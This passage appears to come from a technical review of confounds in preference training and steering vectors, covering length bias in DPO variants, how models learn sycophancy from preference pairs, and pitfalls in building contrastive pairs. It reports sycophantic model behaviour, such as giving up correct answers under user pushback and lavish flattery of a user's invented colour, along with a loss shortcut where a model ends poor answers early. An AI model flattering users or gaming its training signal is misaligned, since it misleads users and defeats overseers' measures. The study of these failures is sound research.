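Lu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a set of pairs with quality ratings from GPT-4, to test the effect of length. They made two subsets of 27,000 pairs each, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They then used DPO to train Tulu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, separately on each subset. The model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before DPO, 51.0 after DPO on the longer-chosen pairs, and 40.6 after DPO on the shorter-chosen pairs. Its score for following precise instructions was 37.9 after the first run and 6.0 after the second.

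Training on pairs in which the shorter response always wins also teaches brevity, so the collapse alone doesn't prove that the sum caused it. Better evidence comes from repeating the experiment on the same pairs with a loss that compares equal numbers of tokens. The average for the shorter-chosen pairs then recovered to 49.7, close to the 50.8 for the longer-chosen pairs. Only the loss had changed, so the unequal sums must have caused most of the collapse.

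### Three ways to correct the loss for length

Park and colleagues keep the sum and add a term for the difference in length. If $u$ is the lead of the chosen response in implicit reward, their loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. They derive it by subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward that the finished model should maximise. The plus sign can look like a bonus for length, but it has the opposite effect. When a long response wins, the added term already accounts for part of the win, so the model has less left to learn. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a gap of 60 tokens, the term is 0.6. At the start of training, the weight on the pair is then 0.35 if the longer response won and 0.65 if the shorter one did, instead of 0.5 for both.

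This made answers much shorter than ordinary DPO did at the same $\beta$, with no significant change in win rate. Compared with ordinary DPO runs that used a larger $\beta$ to produce answers of similar length, it improved win rates by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on TL;DR. The result is more convincing because the judge was GPT-4, which is known to favour long answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's win rate under GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens it used.

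Another approach, length normalisation, divides each sum by the number of its terms. In the invoice example, both replies then average 0.1 per token, so neither scores higher. Lu and colleagues tried a version that multiplies both averages by the mean length of the two responses, here 50 tokens, to keep the rewards on their usual scale.

Lu and colleagues preferred down-sampling, which they call SamPO. It counts the tokens in the shorter response, draws the same number at random from the longer one, and sums only those. The 80-token reply would contribute 20 of its tokens, matching the 20-token reply's total log-ratio of 2. Lu and colleagues argue that this preserves the variation between tokens, which averaging smooths away. On the full UltraFeedback set, Tulu 2 scored 53.0 with down-sampling, 52.4 with averaging and 52.8 with ordinary DPO. These differences are small and reported without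 error margins. Averaging controlled length better, with a mean answer length of 283 tokens, compared with 339 for down-sampling, 372 for ordinary DPO and 262 before training. Llama 3 8B Instruct hardly needed either method, because its answers stayed at about 420 tokens even under ordinary DPO. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its thorough earlier training.

Bias-Adjusted DPO, by Ferrara and colleagues, tries to estimate how much annotators favour length, whereas the methods above treat length as a problem in the formula or as something to discourage. It marks a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. It then adds a number $\theta$ to the lead $u$ when the long response won and subtracts it when the short one did. Training fits $\theta$ to the votes along with the model. With $\theta = 0.8$, about the value learned by the small model, a win for a long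 response starts with a weight of 0.31. Pairs of similar length are unaffected.

The comparison of methods used MultiPref votes held out from training. The gap in the table is the accuracy of the implicit reward at predicting votes on pairs that differ markedly in length, minus its accuracy on the other pairs. A model that has learned the annotators' preference for length should do better on the first group, which gives a positive gap.

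| Training | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap | Tokens, 8B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| Length term, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| Down-sampling | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| Learned bias, one shared $\theta$ | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

Down-sampling made the small model's answers longer than ordinary DPO did. It corrects the length bias that comes from summing over tokens, but the annotators still preferred long responses, and the model could still learn that preference from the sampled tokens. Down-sampling may even have prolonged this learning, because long preferred responses build up a margin over rejected ones more slowly and so keep more weight in training. The model did end up further from its starting point than under DPO. Correcting the sum therefore can't be relied on to remove the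 effect of annotators' preference for length.

The length term removed most of the added tokens, but the negative gap suggests that it overcorrected, leaving an implicit reward that favored short responses. The strength of the correction matters a great deal. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens and used more Markdown than before, which suggests that penalizing one feature can shift the bias to another. The learned bias removed only about half of the added length but brought the gap close to zero. Whether half is the right amount depends on how much of the extra length was useful. A separate reward model couldn't determine this, because its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model's answers rose with their length.

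### When normalisation rewards short answers

Length normalisation has its own weakness, particularly in methods that drop the reference model. The best known of these, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), scores a response as $\beta$ times the average log-probability of its tokens, and its loss pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's by a set margin. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) point out in *REFA* that this average is itself related to length. They found that two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, were less uncertain per token in longer UltraFeedback responses. Later tokens are presumably easier to predict because more text comes before them.

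A short response therefore tends to score lower than a long one, and the loss decreases when rejected responses score lower. Suppose a poor answer has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token at 80 tokens and −1.5 when it stops after 20. With $\beta = 2$, its score falls from −2 to −3. The chosen response's lead grows by one point, although the model has learned nothing about what was wrong with the answer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model can reduce the loss by ending poor answers early.

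They present the link between length and uncertainty as a conjecture, and their measurements show the link but not truncated answers. The shortcut also can't work literally on a fixed set of pairs, because training doesn't change the length of the rejected texts. It would have to work through what the model learns about when to stop, or through new answers the model writes between training rounds.

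Results from Lu and colleagues are closer to direct evidence. After SimPO training on Anthropic's dialogues, a Pythia model's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 after DPO. For a prompt whose preferred response offered to send some links, the SimPO model answered only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so the win rate didn't reveal the problem. On TL;DR, where SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens and were sometimes ungrammatical, the win rate was 33%. SimPO doesn't always shorten answers, though. With Tulu 2 on UltraFeedback, its answers averaged 336 tokens, longer than before training.

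The remedy that Gupta and colleagues propose acts on the end-of-sequence token, the special token with which a model ends its answer. They add this penalty to the loss for every response $y$ to a prompt:

$$\lambda\, P_\theta(\text{end at } |y|)\,\max(0,\, L - |y|)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model ends the answer where $y$ ends, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $L$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. If the longest response has 80 tokens, a 20-token response has a shortfall of 60, so a high probability of stopping there leads to a large penalty. The longest response has no penalty.

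The penalty applies to good and bad responses alike, so it also discourages good short answers. Raising $\lambda$ made answers steadily longer, and a moderate value gave the best results. Gupta and colleagues also built versions that shorten answers or aim for a budget of 128 to 512 tokens, and again found that strict enforcement lowered quality. Their full method beat SimPO on a Llama 3 8B base model, with a length-adjusted win rate of 25.6% to SimPO's 22.0%. But the method also learns from several responses to each prompt at once, so the gain can't be credited to the stopping penalty alone.

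### Are longer answers simply better?

A longer answer can contain an explanation, a caveat or a second example that the shorter one lacks, and people may be right to prefer it. All these corrections, however, assume that annotators favour length more than they should. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate when it brings more information. In the Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues studied, factual correctness tended to go with verbosity, which also counts against this assumption.

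Votes alone can't establish how much of the preference for longer answers reflects quality and how much reflects bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raising the true value of every long response and lowering every annotator's length bias by the same amount leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The 73% win rate in MultiPref corresponds to an advantage of about 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Longer answers might really be 1 point better, or no better, with annotators biased by 1 point, or anything in between. More votes from the same annotators wouldn't help. Separating quality from bias requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from their preferences, or a few annotators known to be unbiased.

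Correctness in school mathematics is such a measure, because an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define length bias more narrowly. It requires that, with correctness held fixed, verbosity should not change how reliably a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. The model does not have to ignore length altogether.

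Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced 100 solutions to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and one correct and one incorrect solution were picked for each question. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so length was a poor guide to which was right. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, and these versions averaged 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

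None of the five reward models tested met this standard. An older one, based on DeBERTa, chose between concise correct and incorrect solutions no better than chance, but it chose correctly much more often when the correct solution was verbose. It would have looked competent at mathematics on a test set where the right answers happened to be longer. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one.

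These results answer part of the objection. The DeBERTa model rewarded words that made no difference to correctness, so at least some reward for length is unearned. But the newer models show that a blanket correction can also do harm, by penalising correct answers for being long. Disliking padding is reasonable, since few people want 477 words where 171 would do, but it becomes a fault when it outweighs correctness.

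Fein and colleagues also used the verbose and concise solutions to remove the bias from finished reward models. The mean difference in activations between the two forms, scaled to length 1, gave them a direction $p$ for verbosity, and they subtracted each response's component along it:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

These contrastive pairs are meant to differ in length but not in correctness. Subtracting the length direction narrowed the score gap between concise and verbose solutions in both kinds of reward model. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark for reward models, the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's scores fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, a direction built from one kind of text doesn't always work on another. For one test on open-ended requests, Fein and colleagues built new directions from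 similar requests instead of reusing the ones from mathematics.

The objection is also hardest to test on open-ended answers, because there is often no agreed way to hold quality fixed while length changes. The invoice set falls in between. Some of the extra words in an honest reply are part of the admission, so a length correction that treated them as bias would penalise part of the honesty. A fairer test would use a brief and a padded version of each admission, with the same facts in both, and check that each version beats the cover-up equally often.

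## Sycophantic tone learned from neutral questions

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy, is harder to spot than length, which can be counted. A model can learn it from pairs that look like ordinary good and bad answers to ordinary questions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish their training data and a copy of the model from each stage.

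The test has two turns. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and the user then objects with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "Isn't that the wrong answer?". All 49 models in the study had answered the 1,000 questions correctly at first, so any changed answer was wrong. OLMo 3 changed its answer in 12.5% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 31.6% after DPO. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the rate was 33.0%. The model replies with a single letter, so the test measures agreement rather than a flattering tone.

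### Pairs from two writers

The DPO data contains about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, OLMo's developers used the recipe of Geng and colleagues, in which Qwen3-32B writes every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writes every rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The rest are longer conversations. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with only the pairs written by the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 38.1% according to their table, or 35% according to their text. With only the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, it rose to 21.1%.

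The two Qwen models differ greatly on the same test. The larger one gave way 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. To find out whether this ratio mattered, Blank and colleagues generated new responses to the same prompts with nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, always pairing two models from one family. They trained 15 more students on the results and compared each student's rate with

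$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the chosen and the rejected writer. This log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

The choice of a log-ratio follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose one writer produces every chosen response, with probabilities $p_C(y)$, and another produces every rejected response, with probabilities $p_R(y)$. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

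$$\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

The score that best fits the labels is therefore $\ln(p_C/p_R)$, which is high for anything the chosen writer does more often than the rejected writer, whether or not it improves the answer. Sycophancy rates only approximate these probabilities, because the training prompts almost never include a user who objects.

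The formula also helps explain how a student can become more sycophantic than either of its teachers. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time, and its student 38.1%. Similarly, training on pairs with one extra bold heading led to answers with far more headings than any training answer had.

### Sycophancy or size?

In the table, the percentage after each writer is its own rate on the test. Each student started at 12.5%.

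| Chosen writer | Rejected writer | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
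| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |

Swapping the labels in the original pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%, so the direction of the contrast matters. The swap also lowered the student's accuracy on the full exam set to 39.3%, from 57.7% with the original labels, partly because the student often hit the 16-token limit before giving an answer. The student also learned Qwen3-0.6B's wordy style.

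It is less clear that the students respond to the difference in sycophancy, because in most of these pairs the more sycophantic writer is also the larger model. In the Qwen3-14B and 4B pairs, the larger writer was slightly less sycophantic, yet the student trained to prefer it nearly doubled its sycophancy rate. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the larger writer was also less sycophantic, but the students' rates followed the writers' sycophancy rather than their size. In a calculation from the published rates of the 16 students with two writers, the log-ratio of the writers' sizes gives an $R^2$ of about 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the log-ratio of their sycophancy. Writer size is therefore a confound in Blank and colleagues' experiment. Larger models may share some other habit, such as readiness to revise an answer on request, that raises the student's rate.

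This matters for the remedy Blank and colleagues suggest, which is to have similarly sycophantic models write the chosen and rejected responses, because Qwen3-14B and 4B would have passed such a check. In practice, they recommend letting a judge select responses from many models, and the evidence for that is better. Tülu 3 8B, whose developers built its preference data this way, became less sycophantic during DPO, falling from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. But the judged half of OLMo's data still raised the rate by almost nine points, so a mixed pool reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it.

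### Why single pairs look harmless

A person reading these pairs one at a time would mostly see a good answer next to a worse one. Only 4% of OLMo's data is multi-turn conversations. Keyword searches and an AI check found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. In those pairs, both responses do what the user asks, and the chosen one does it better.

A pattern too weak to notice in individual pairs can be clear across a data set. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chosen writer opens 12% of its responses with a deferential phrase such as "Good point", and the rejected writer opens 10% that way. In 50 pairs, a reader would expect to see the phrase in six chosen responses and five rejected ones. Guessing the chosen response from the phrase alone would be right 51% of the time. But in 125,000 pairs the expected counts are 15,000 and 12,500, and chance would typically shift the difference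 by only about 160. DPO trains on all of the pairs, so it can learn a tendency that no reader would notice. Blank and colleagues did not identify which phrases or habits produce the effect in the real data.

One method used to look for the responsible pairs compares the model's activations on the test questions before and after DPO, then finds training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in the same direction. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 had little effect on the sycophantic tone.

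A second method, logit-linear selection, uses an instruction telling the model to yield to social pressure. It selects the pairs in which that instruction raises the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. Students trained on the top 25,000 pairs were at most three points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones, and with OLMo's own training settings there was no difference. Removing the top 25,000 pairs from the full set did not reduce sycophancy. The method did work on an older collection of preference data, so it does not fail in general.

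Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the data. They also cite the rise in sycophancy from 14.3% with 10,000 randomly drawn pairs to 31.1% with 75,000. This is weaker evidence than the failed filters, because a random subset keeps the same share of any bad pairs. It does show that discarding most of the data at random may not eliminate the problem.

Changing the loss did not solve the problem. KTO, SimPO and four other methods that learn from rejected responses produced rates between 32% and 45%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses gave a rate of 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. This fits the idea that the contrast between the writers of the chosen and rejected responses causes most of the increase.

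### Labels that favour agreement

A more familiar explanation is that annotators reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this using mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's stance and the other does not. If annotators tend to prefer the endorsing response, a reward model can learn to favor agreement in general. This can happen even when the data covers both sides of every issue, because the model learns to favor whatever stance the user takes rather than a particular opinion.

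Blank and colleagues found that this could not explain their result. An AI judge that was not shown which response was chosen scored each one from 0 to 1 on how strongly it endorsed the user's stance. Chosen responses scored 0.010 lower on average. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen 10.6% of the time. If the students had learned directly from these labels, they should have become better at correcting users.

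Other data sets do contain such a preference. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then predicted human preferences from those features. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised the chance of being preferred.

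Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer higher than a truthful one for 95% of 266 common misconceptions. But the truthful answers corrected the user without giving details, while each sycophantic answer was the most highly rated of 4,096 attempts to sound convincing. When the truthful answer also explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% was therefore probably due to a preference for detail and persuasive writing. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer truthful answers that explained the error, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

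*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how much responses agreed with the user in three human preference datasets and checked whether the user's claim warranted agreement. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The agreement gap is the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

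| Data set | Chosen agrees more | Equal | Chosen agrees less | Gap | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gaps are small overall and often largest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap exceeded 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not broadly teach flattery, but they warn that a model may still generalise from deserved agreement to agreement of every kind. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured responses that validated mistaken claims about morals and relationships. This is consistent with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which predicts the strongest bias where people judge answers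 to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's voters do. All the gaps are raw differences, so they also include any preference for longer or warmer responses that happen to agree.

AI judges can favor sycophancy more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three commercial models judge pairs of responses to questions that express an opinion. The models preferred the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were split about evenly. A written rule against sycophancy doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma compared responses under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Penalizing that weight made the reward less sensitive to users' opinions.

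Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy from already trained reward models by subtracting a direction for it, as they had done for length, but the results were less consistent. On multiple-choice mathematics, the rate at which one small reward model abandoned a correct judgement when the user suggested a wrong answer fell from 59.6% to 42.2% after the subtraction. For another model, the rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

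### Disagreement about the training stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every published training stage of three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

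On a benchmark where users push back against correct answers, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 7B gave way only from 60.5% to 63.8%. This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, who tested the same model. The difference probably comes from the strength of the challenges. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalate from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, while the challenges in Blank and colleagues' main test only assert or hint that the answer is wrong. When Blank and colleagues used challenges that named a specific wrong option, the model gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, which left almost no room for an increase. DPO seems to have made the model yield to weak pressure as well as the strong pressure it already yielded to after earlier training.

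For Tülu 3, both groups found that the official DPO stage made the model keep its correct answers more often, but Yang and colleagues also found that the same stage raised its agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 points. Their results show that much of the sycophancy can already be present before a model is trained on preference pairs, but not that those pairs are harmless.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They built a direction from pairs of single-letter answers that agreed or disagreed with the user, with A and B balanced, and measured how strongly each training text activated it. Chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones on average in all three model families. The highest-scoring data sets came from supervised fine-tuning and often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. Although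 it was built from single letters, the direction seems to respond to a warm tone as well as to agreement, which makes a high score hard to interpret.

### Flattery and length in Gemini's answers

Length complicates the measurement further. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited eight versions of Google's Gemini models with 350 prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. An AI judge rated 8,830 responses from 1 to 5. In a sample of 1,200 responses, Keough compared response length with the sycophancy scores from a panel of four AI judges, using Spearman's $\rho$, a rank correlation from −1 to 1.

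| Type of prompt | Correlation of length with sycophancy |
|---|---|
| All prompts | +0.178 |
| User claims authority to press a false statement | +0.548 |
| User asks for help with something unethical | +0.510 |
| User demands praise | −0.163 |

Keough allows two explanations for the positive correlations. The judges may score longer responses as more sycophantic simply because they are longer, or longer responses may really contain more flattery, since praise adds words. The correlation reversed when users demanded praise, with the most sycophantic answers being short and effusive, which counts against the idea that the judges responded only to length. In one example, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", and the model called the user a visionary and compared the invention to Leonardo's sfumato.

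The reversal doesn't rule out a partial length bias, because very strong praise could outweigh it. Another possible explanation is that some runs used a system prompt telling Gemini to challenge false premises, which may have changed both how long its responses were and how much they flattered. Keough did not control for length and recommends holding it fixed in any study meant to settle the question.

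The scores are also uncertain. The main judge was one of the Gemini models under test. Its sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with human ratings of the same 73 responses. The five human raters were Keough, three members of Keough's family and one other person.

If the pattern is real, the sycophantic response would tend to be longer when the user claims authority and shorter when the user wants praise. In a set that mixes both kinds of pair, sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses could therefore have the same average length even though length is still a confound within each kind. A length penalty might discourage long-winded deference to a supposed expert, but it would favour "You are a visionary" over a longer, more honest reply.

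## Sentence pairs for steering vectors

Steering vectors involve no training, so researchers have no loss function in which to correct for length or tone. They must therefore prevent confounds mostly through how they build the pairs, and the common methods exclude quite different confounds.

### Fixed answers, free responses and single words

In Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition, the two sides of a pair differ only in the answer letter, so neither can be longer, warmer or more formal than the other. For example, one question is about whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with A for yes and B for no.

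The answer letter still differs within each pair. In plots of the activations, answers always separated into A and B. They separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal this happened suddenly at layer 10 of the smaller Llama 2 model. A vector from a much earlier layer would therefore contain little of the behaviour, however clean the pairs were.

The options can also introduce a confound. The slang question tests corrigibility, which means willingness to let people change the model, and the corrigible answer begins with "Yes". If every corrigible answer in the set began that way, the vector could capture saying yes. Likewise, if the honest option were always longer, the letter for the honest option would always be the letter for the longer one too, even though both sides of the pair have the same number of tokens.

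Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that compares whole responses. Given the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy or humour, the pipeline generates prompts that draw out opposite behaviours. The vector is the difference in activations between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. This avoids the format gap between multiple-choice answer letters and ordinary prose, but the subtraction doesn't control for length, register or tone. Sycophantic responses, for example, usually contain praise, which makes them warmer and often longer.

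Anthropic checks a vector by adding it to the model's activations and looking at what the model writes. With the sycophancy vector added, the model flatters the user, so the vector contains sycophancy. But a vector that also contained warmth and length would pass the same check. Anthropic also used the vectors to search a large set of real conversations for risky training data. Models trained on the conversations that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector became the most sycophantic. Some of those conversations were requests for romantic or sexual role-play. These requests may teach sycophancy, or the vector may partly respond to an affectionate tone.

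A third method leaves out the response. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) puts "You are honest" or "You are dishonest" before the same question and stops before the model answers. The activations at the last token are about 95% the same. If the model continued, it might say that the capital of France is Paris in one case and Berlin in the other, so Clark argues that the remaining difference must contain the information that determines the answer. Clark adds that some of this information may be in earlier tokens, which the model can still use as it writes.

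Without responses, the pairs can't differ in response length or style, but they still differ in everything else that the one word brings with it. "Dishonest" is a negative word, and an instruction containing it tells the model to do something that chatbots are trained to avoid. Clark found that models given such instructions often refuse or comment on the role they are playing, so the difference at the last token may include reluctance as well as dishonesty. It may also include the word itself. To filter this out, *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method that uses contrasting lists of words, drops clues that repeat the target word or a form of it.

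Clean pairs don't guarantee a useful vector either. Clark tested steering toward and away from honesty on 1,360 moral dilemmas with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. On Clark's measure of targeted change, a fixed vector computed by simple arithmetic scored 0 and ordinary prompting scored 4.5. An adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights, scored 31.2 after training on 800 pairs that each differed by a single word. But the adapter also flipped 47% of the answers to control questions unrelated to honesty, such as arithmetic and favourite colours, compared with 13.4% for prompting. These side effects may come from the adapter's training rather than the pairs.

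### Balanced letters, uneven effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced 40 data sets so that the wanted answer was A as often as B. Which letter marked the wanted answer still affected the results in both chat models they tested.

Tan and colleagues measured how far a vector moves the model's answer to each question. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they subtracted the other letter's logit from the wanted letter's logit. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. They then fitted a line to these differences, and its slope is the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector moves the model away from the wanted answer, which happened for almost half the questions in several data sets.

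Steerability often depended on which letter marked the wanted answer. The models were easier to steer when that letter was B in the corrigibility data set that contains the slang question, and when it was A in a data set about self-awareness. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", steering tended to work better toward "Yes". These two features explained much of the variation between questions in some data sets and very little in others.

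Balancing the pairs removes the letter from the average difference, but the model may still respond differently to the vector when the wanted answer is A than when it is B. An average over a balanced test set would hide this, so the results have to be split by letter. If the slope were 2 for B and −0.5 for A (invented figures), the average would be 0.75, even though the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions.

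### A reasoning vector that changed the label

The letter problem is much worse when the answer label and the trait coincide. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a vector meant to repair a gap in logical reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had to label a second statement as an entailment or a contradiction of the first. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

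The model labelled almost everything an entailment, so it got nearly all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. Yuan and Vlachos then built a steering vector by subtracting its average activations on failures from those on successes. Because the successes were almost all entailments and the failures almost all contradictions, the vector could capture the difference between the labels rather than between good and bad reasoning.

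At first the vector seemed to work perfectly. When they added it only to questions from the kinds of rule that the model had failed, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%. The transfer test was to add it to 500 questions of the kinds that the model already handled well. A real improvement in reasoning should have left those answers alone, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. All 298 wrong answers were false contradictions. (The direction of the effect is puzzling, since successes minus failures should point toward "entailment".)

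Other tests support the same diagnosis. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only during the reasoning corrected none of the contradictions, while adding it only at the label corrected all of them. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding 3 to the logit of the favoured label gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector. The problem also occurs with sentences more natural than the artificial ones about Alice and Bob. A vector built from failures on MNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs, reduced accuracy to 35.4% on questions the model had been getting right at least 95% of the time.

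Even a vector computed after randomly shuffling the success and failure labels changed every entailment answer to a contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the vector still lying close to the label direction. They also rescale every vector to a standard magnitude before adding it, which probably contributed. Shuffling should leave only a small accidental difference between the groups, but rescaling makes that difference as strong as a real signal. Similarly, if a set of pairs contains little of the intended trait, a small difference in length or tone could determine most of the vector's direction.

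Yuan and Vlachos list balancing the labels among successes and failures as one remedy. That would have been impossible here, because the model had no correct contradictions to put among the successes. Multiple-choice pairs with assigned letters avoid this problem, because researchers choose which letter goes on which side rather than relying on the model's output.

### A professional email and a text to a friend

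Some pairs contrast two instructions instead of two answers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses 50 such pairs for each of five traits. Its example for formality pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went."

The instructions are seven and eight words long, but they ask for replies that differ in genre, audience, content and length. One is an email to people at work that should summarise results, probably with figures. The other is a text message to a friend, which can say that it was a rough few months. The email will almost certainly be longer. A model that has just read an instruction is already preparing its reply, so activations recorded at that point can reflect all these differences, which a token count of the instructions would not show.

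The resulting vector might make a model's language more formal, but it might also push the model toward emails, business topics or longer answers. A formality classifier wouldn't separate these effects, because longer, more businesslike answers would probably score as more formal too.

A closer pair would use prompts for a formal and an informal email to the same manager about the same quarter, each email about 100 words long. The situation should stay fixed when a developer wants a vector that makes a reply more formal without turning it into an email. This design is less suited to a vector meant to describe how a model represents formal situations. Linguists tie register to audience and purpose, so holding these constant arguably removes part of what formality is.

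The example pairs for other traits have similar problems to different degrees. The agreeableness instructions are to write a warm, supportive response to a colleague's proposal and to write a sharp rejection, so the pair differs in both tone and verdict. A polite rejection and a rude acceptance would separate tone from verdict. The sentiment pair, an enthusiastic product review and a negative one, is better matched.

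### Vectors that behaviour cannot tell apart

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main subject is a different limit on what steering can show. They prove that under certain assumptions many different vectors have the same effect on a model's output. For a prompt $x$, a vector $v$ and a steering strength $\alpha$, they approximate the logits as

$$o(x,v,\alpha) \approx o_0(x) + \alpha\,J(x)\,v$$

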